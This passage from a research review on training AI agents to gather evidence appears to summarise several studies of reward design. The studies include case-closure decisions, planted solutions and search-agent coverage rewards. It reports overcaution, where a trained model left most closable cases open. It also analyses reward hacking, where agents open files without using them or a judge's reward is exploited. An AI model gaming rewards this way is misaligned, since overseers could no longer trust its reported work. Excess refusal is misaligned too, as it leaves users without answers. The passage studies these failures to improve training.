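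The gains almost disappeared on DataTrace's main test. Qwen3-30B-A3B was right in 5 of 128 runs both before and after training, and its supported answers rose from two to four. The stronger Qwen3.6-27B went from 75 correct answers to 77, and from 65 supported answers to 67. Neither model's improvement is large enough to rule out chance. The main test covers nine kinds of fault, whereas unsupported answers in the training experiments came mostly from renamed columns. The training may therefore have corrected one shortcut more than it created a general habit of seeking evidence.

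These results don't show how often the trained agents opened incident reports, the source that the untrained agents most clearly neglected. They also don't show how much time or compute the extra reading took, which matters when a model can already guess correctly 95% of the time.

### Learning when to close a case

Every DataTrace task has an answer, but some investigations should end without one. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) trained a model to decide whether it had enough evidence to close a case. Their 731 cases came from vehicle defect investigations, server fault records, and reports on aviation, rail, shipping and chemical accidents.

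The agent starts with a brief, a few items of evidence and a list of neutral titles for the rest. On each turn it writes down its hypotheses and can request up to 12 more items. It has 15 turns to either close the case by naming a cause or leave it open and say what is missing.

In one case, a small plane failed to climb on two takeoffs and hit trees on the third. A compression test after the accident found a weak cylinder, but no one oversaw the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official report found a partial loss of engine power "for undetermined reasons". Before imitation training, Qwen3.5-9B treated the weak cylinder as proof of an engine failure and closed the case. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the precise cause could not be determined, but closed the case anyway. After imitation training, Qwen3.5-9B left the case open because of the unsupervised test and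 the missing records.

For the imitation stage, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which could see the official analysis and the correct decision, wrote example investigations. Bi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 545 of these. They then used GRPO with a reward of +1 for the right decision about closing and −1 for the wrong one, minus penalties for faults such as citing unread evidence or taking more than six turns.

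The main test has 64 cases from official reports. The agent should close 23 of them and leave the other 41 open. An answer is overstated if it presents something as established when the evidence only suggests it. GPT-6 Sol judged the last two columns.

| Model | Closed when it should | Left open when it should | Overstated | Right cause, not overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 81.2% | 18.7% | 97% | 3% |
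| After imitation | 44.9% | 93.5% | 35% | 43% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 81.2% | 85.4% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 58.5% | 91% | 9% |

Imitation made the model much more careful but hardly better at finding causes. The trained model named the right cause in 56% of cases, compared with 54% before training and 84% for Gemini. It also became too cautious, leaving open more than half of the cases that could be closed, and GRPO corrected the excess caution.

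Because GPT-6 Sol was judging a model it had taught, Bi and colleagues repeated the assessment with Claude Sonnet 5. This second judge found overstatement in 81% of the untrained model's answers, 11% of its answers after imitation, 20% after GRPO, and 55% of Gemini's answers. The rates differed greatly between the two judges, but both ranked the models in the same order.

A model could also score well by recognizing the source of a report. US aviation and vehicle-defect investigations in this collection mostly end without identifying a cause, while reports from the other agencies mostly give one. A rule that looks only at the source scores 83.0%, averaged over the two kinds of case, and the fully trained model scores 83.3%. When Bi and colleagues compared only cases from the same source, where that rule scores 50%, the model scored 48.2% before training, 60.4% after imitation and 74.1% after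 GRPO. The 74.1% may be slightly too high, because they chose the final version partly by its results on 22 of the 64 test cases.

### Taking away the grounds for a conclusion

Bi and colleagues also tested whether the decision to close depended on the evidence. They took 23 cases that had enough evidence to close and removed every item that GPT-6 Sol had cited for its conclusion. As a control, they removed the same number of other items from the same cases.

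| Model | Closed with other items removed | Closed with the grounds removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 92.8% | 87.0% | −5.8 points |
| After imitation | 52.2% | 26.1% | −26.1 points |
| After imitation and GRPO | 76.8% | 60.9% | −15.9 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 92.8% | −7.2 points |

An agent that relies on the cited evidence should close far fewer cases when that evidence is removed. By this measure, imitation made the model depend more on evidence, and GRPO then reversed part of that improvement while making its decisions more accurate. On 20 cases where the removed facts did not seem to appear elsewhere in the file, the drop in the closure rate shrank from 23.3 points after imitation to 5.0 after GRPO. The samples are small, and a model could sometimes have good grounds for closing a case that GPT-6 Sol hadn't cited.

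GRPO also shortened the average investigation from 5.5 turns to 4.6. On the 20 largest files, the fully trained model closed 93% of the closable cases when it chose its own evidence but only 61% when it received the whole file. Yet it identified the main cause more often with the whole file. Training a model to make the right decision can evidently lead it to close a case after reading only a small part of the file.

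Imitation helped here but backfired in DataTrace, possibly because Bi and colleagues included investigations that ended without a conclusion. When they left those out, the model closed every case it should have left open, and it overstated 84% of its answers. The DataTrace demonstrations all ended in a correct diagnosis, so they could teach the model to give a diagnosis but not to withhold one. This explanation needs a direct test, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and Bi and colleagues didn't measure evidence recall.

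To seek evidence, an agent must recognize that a case should stay open and also identify what is missing, so that it can choose what to open next. After imitation training, the model named the specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open.

### Training on a narrow set of tasks

Training can also affect how an agent responds to evidence it wasn't looking for. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Cohere's Command A Reasoning on successful runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. They trained another copy on about the same amount of material from a broader range of command-line tasks, then tested both copies on AppWorld with the solution planted.

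| Result on AppWorld | Trained on AppWorld | Trained on broader tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 44.2% | 34.5% |
| Success at least once in ten attempts | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Used the solution on one attempt | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Used the solution at least once in ten attempts | 26.9% | 41.5% |

The AppWorld model was more reliable on a single attempt, but over ten attempts it solved fewer tasks and used the planted solution less often. (The paper's text gives 29.8% for the last row instead of 26.9%.) Engländer and colleagues conclude that narrow training makes an agent try a smaller range of approaches. They compared two trained models, so the results don't show whether AppWorld training made the original model less attentive or the broader training made it more attentive.

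The AppWorld model also used the planted solution less often on Terminal-Bench, in 40.8% of runs compared with 50.3%, but it found the solution less often too. Once they had found it, both models used it about 62% to 63% of the time. On that benchmark, the narrower training seems to have affected how widely the agent looked, but not how often it used the solution after finding it.

Training on a single kind of task doesn't always make an agent less attentive. On SWE-bench Verified, a model trained on software repairs used the planted solution in 21.5% of runs, compared with 14.8% for a model trained on broader command-line tasks. The repair-trained model also solved 84% of problems over ten attempts, compared with 79% for the other model. These results come from one training run per model, whereas the AppWorld results average three.

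Engländer and colleagues then tried to train agents directly to be more curious. They selected runs with inquisitive opening turns, removed files and put them back partway through a run, and inserted misleading turns from which the agent had to recover. None of these methods made agents more likely to use the planted solution.

They attribute this to expert demonstrations, in which tool results nearly always fit the expert's plan. A model that imitates these demonstrations learns to look for particular information and act on it, but gets little practice in changing course after a surprise. This would also help explain the DataTrace result, since a demonstration that follows the correct path from the start never shows an agent discovering that it has gone wrong.

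### Paying for useful searches

Researchers who train search agents have also tried rewarding the search as well as the answer. In *Scent of Knowledge*, Qian and Liu (2025) based their reward on information foraging theory:

reward = β^max(0, T − 2) × (answer score + α × coverage)

Coverage is the share of the necessary documents that the agent retrieved, and T is the number of steps. The agent needs at least two steps, one to search and one to answer, and each further step multiplies the reward by β, which is below 1. The weight α, also below 1, sets how much coverage counts.

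The table works this out for α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, values chosen for illustration.

| Run | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess, no necessary documents | 2 | 1.000 |
| Correct, all necessary documents | 4 | 1.215 |
| Correct, all necessary documents | 6 | 0.984 |
| Wrong, all necessary documents | 4 | 0.405 |

With these values, gathering all the evidence gets more reward than a correct guess only if it takes at most three extra steps. A developer who sets the step penalty too high would therefore train the agent to guess on the questions that need the longest investigation. The penalty treats time spent as a loss, as foraging theory does, but it doesn't depend on how the current source compares with what the agent could find elsewhere.

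Qian and Liu report that their agent consistently beat the other methods they tested, both on standard question sets and on one they built from live web searches. The agent had also learned from recordings of people browsing, so its lead can't be due entirely to the coverage reward.

*Beyond Outcome Reward* trains the agent to find evidence before training it to answer correctly. The agent first receives a reward of 1 if the text it retrieves contains the correct answer, and in the next stage it receives 1 if it gives the correct answer. With the 3-billion-parameter model, this reduced flawed runs from 23% to 7% and raised the share of questions for which the agent retrieved the answer from 59.5% to 64.5%. Its final answers were also better than those of agents trained only on correctness and those of agents trained from the start on one reward that combined both goals.

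*Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also rewards the agent for retrieving text that contains the true answer, or overlaps with it if the answer is long. *DeepDive* (2025) combines a strict reward for correct answers with one for varying queries, which discourages the agent from repeating a search.

These designs are hard to rank because search agents differ in their document collections, tools and training data. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a controlled study of such training, concludes that researchers don't yet agree on what drives the improvements.

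### Can an agent earn the reward without using the evidence?

The main objection to a coverage reward is that an agent can earn it by opening a file and ignoring the contents. The GRPO reward in DataTrace also does not account for precision. In the exchange-rate example, an agent that opened all 60 artifacts in the workspace before naming the right table would earn a reward of 2, the same as an agent that opened only the three relevant tables.

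Rewarding evidence only when the answer is correct prevents an agent from earning the reward by opening files and submitting any answer. But an agent that can already guess the answer could still open the files just to earn the reward. The reward in the six-round experiment was even easier to exploit, because it counted evidence recall whether or not the diagnosis was correct.

Kwok and colleagues' results don't establish whether their agent learned to seek evidence before acting. Its accuracy rose by 7.5 points. Opening files without using them wouldn't explain that gain, but the training also rewarded correct answers, which could explain it. Kwok and colleagues don't report the trained model's precision or number of steps in that comparison. They tested the effect of hiding evidence on DeepSeek-V4-Flash rather than the trained agent, so that test doesn't show whether training made a model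 rely more on what it opened.

A little evidence suggests that rewarding coverage may not help. An early version of the reward in Bi and colleagues' study also rewarded the agent for covering the evidence and for how well it updated its hypotheses, as judged by another model. They stopped after 17 training steps because accuracy hadn't improved and the judge was rewarding the agent for leaving its hypotheses unchanged. Because the run was short and added two rewards at once, the failure can't be attributed to the coverage reward alone.

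When Bi and colleagues also rewarded every attempt for the judged quality of its conclusion, the model closed only 17.4% of the cases it should have closed. They suggest that when all the attempts in a group were wrong, the judge still scored some of them higher than others, which taught the model to avoid closing cases. Rewarding quality only after a correct decision prevented this collapse, but improved accuracy much less than rewarding the decision alone.

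One remedy is to charge the agent for irrelevant reading. When choosing tasks and runs for training, Kwok and colleagues used a score that subtracts the cost of a run and replaces recall with F1, a measure that combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

An agent that opens only the three relevant tables has an F1 of 1. An agent that opens all 60 artifacts has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.05, so its F1 is about 0.10. Rewarding F1 would discourage indiscriminate scanning, but it would also penalize an agent for ruling out false leads.

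*IG-Search* (2026) instead rewards each search for its effect on the model. It compares the model's confidence in the correct answer after reading the retrieved documents with its confidence after reading documents from unrelated searches. If the retrieved documents make the model more confident, the search gets a positive reward. If they make no difference, the search gets no reward, even if the documents look relevant.

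This is closer to the value of information than counting opened files is. As with the value of information, an agent that is already sure of the answer would earn little by checking, even though DataTrace would class its answer as unsupported. A developer therefore has to decide whether the agent should read to improve its own answer or to leave evidence that others can inspect.

A reward called R-Search serves the second purpose better. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), a model answers the question from the evidence the agent collected, and R-Search scores that answer against the correct one. An agent that opened only irrelevant files would usually earn little. But an agent could still collect the right evidence and ignore it in its own answer.

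A developer could reward the use of evidence directly by training the agent on two versions of the same case, one complete and one without the decisive evidence. The agent would earn the full reward only if it gave the diagnosis in the complete version and declined to give one in the other. Just opening the files wouldn't be enough, because the agent would have to notice what they contained. Bi and colleagues began a training run that included cases with evidence removed, but they stopped it after 28 steps and did only a preliminary evaluation.
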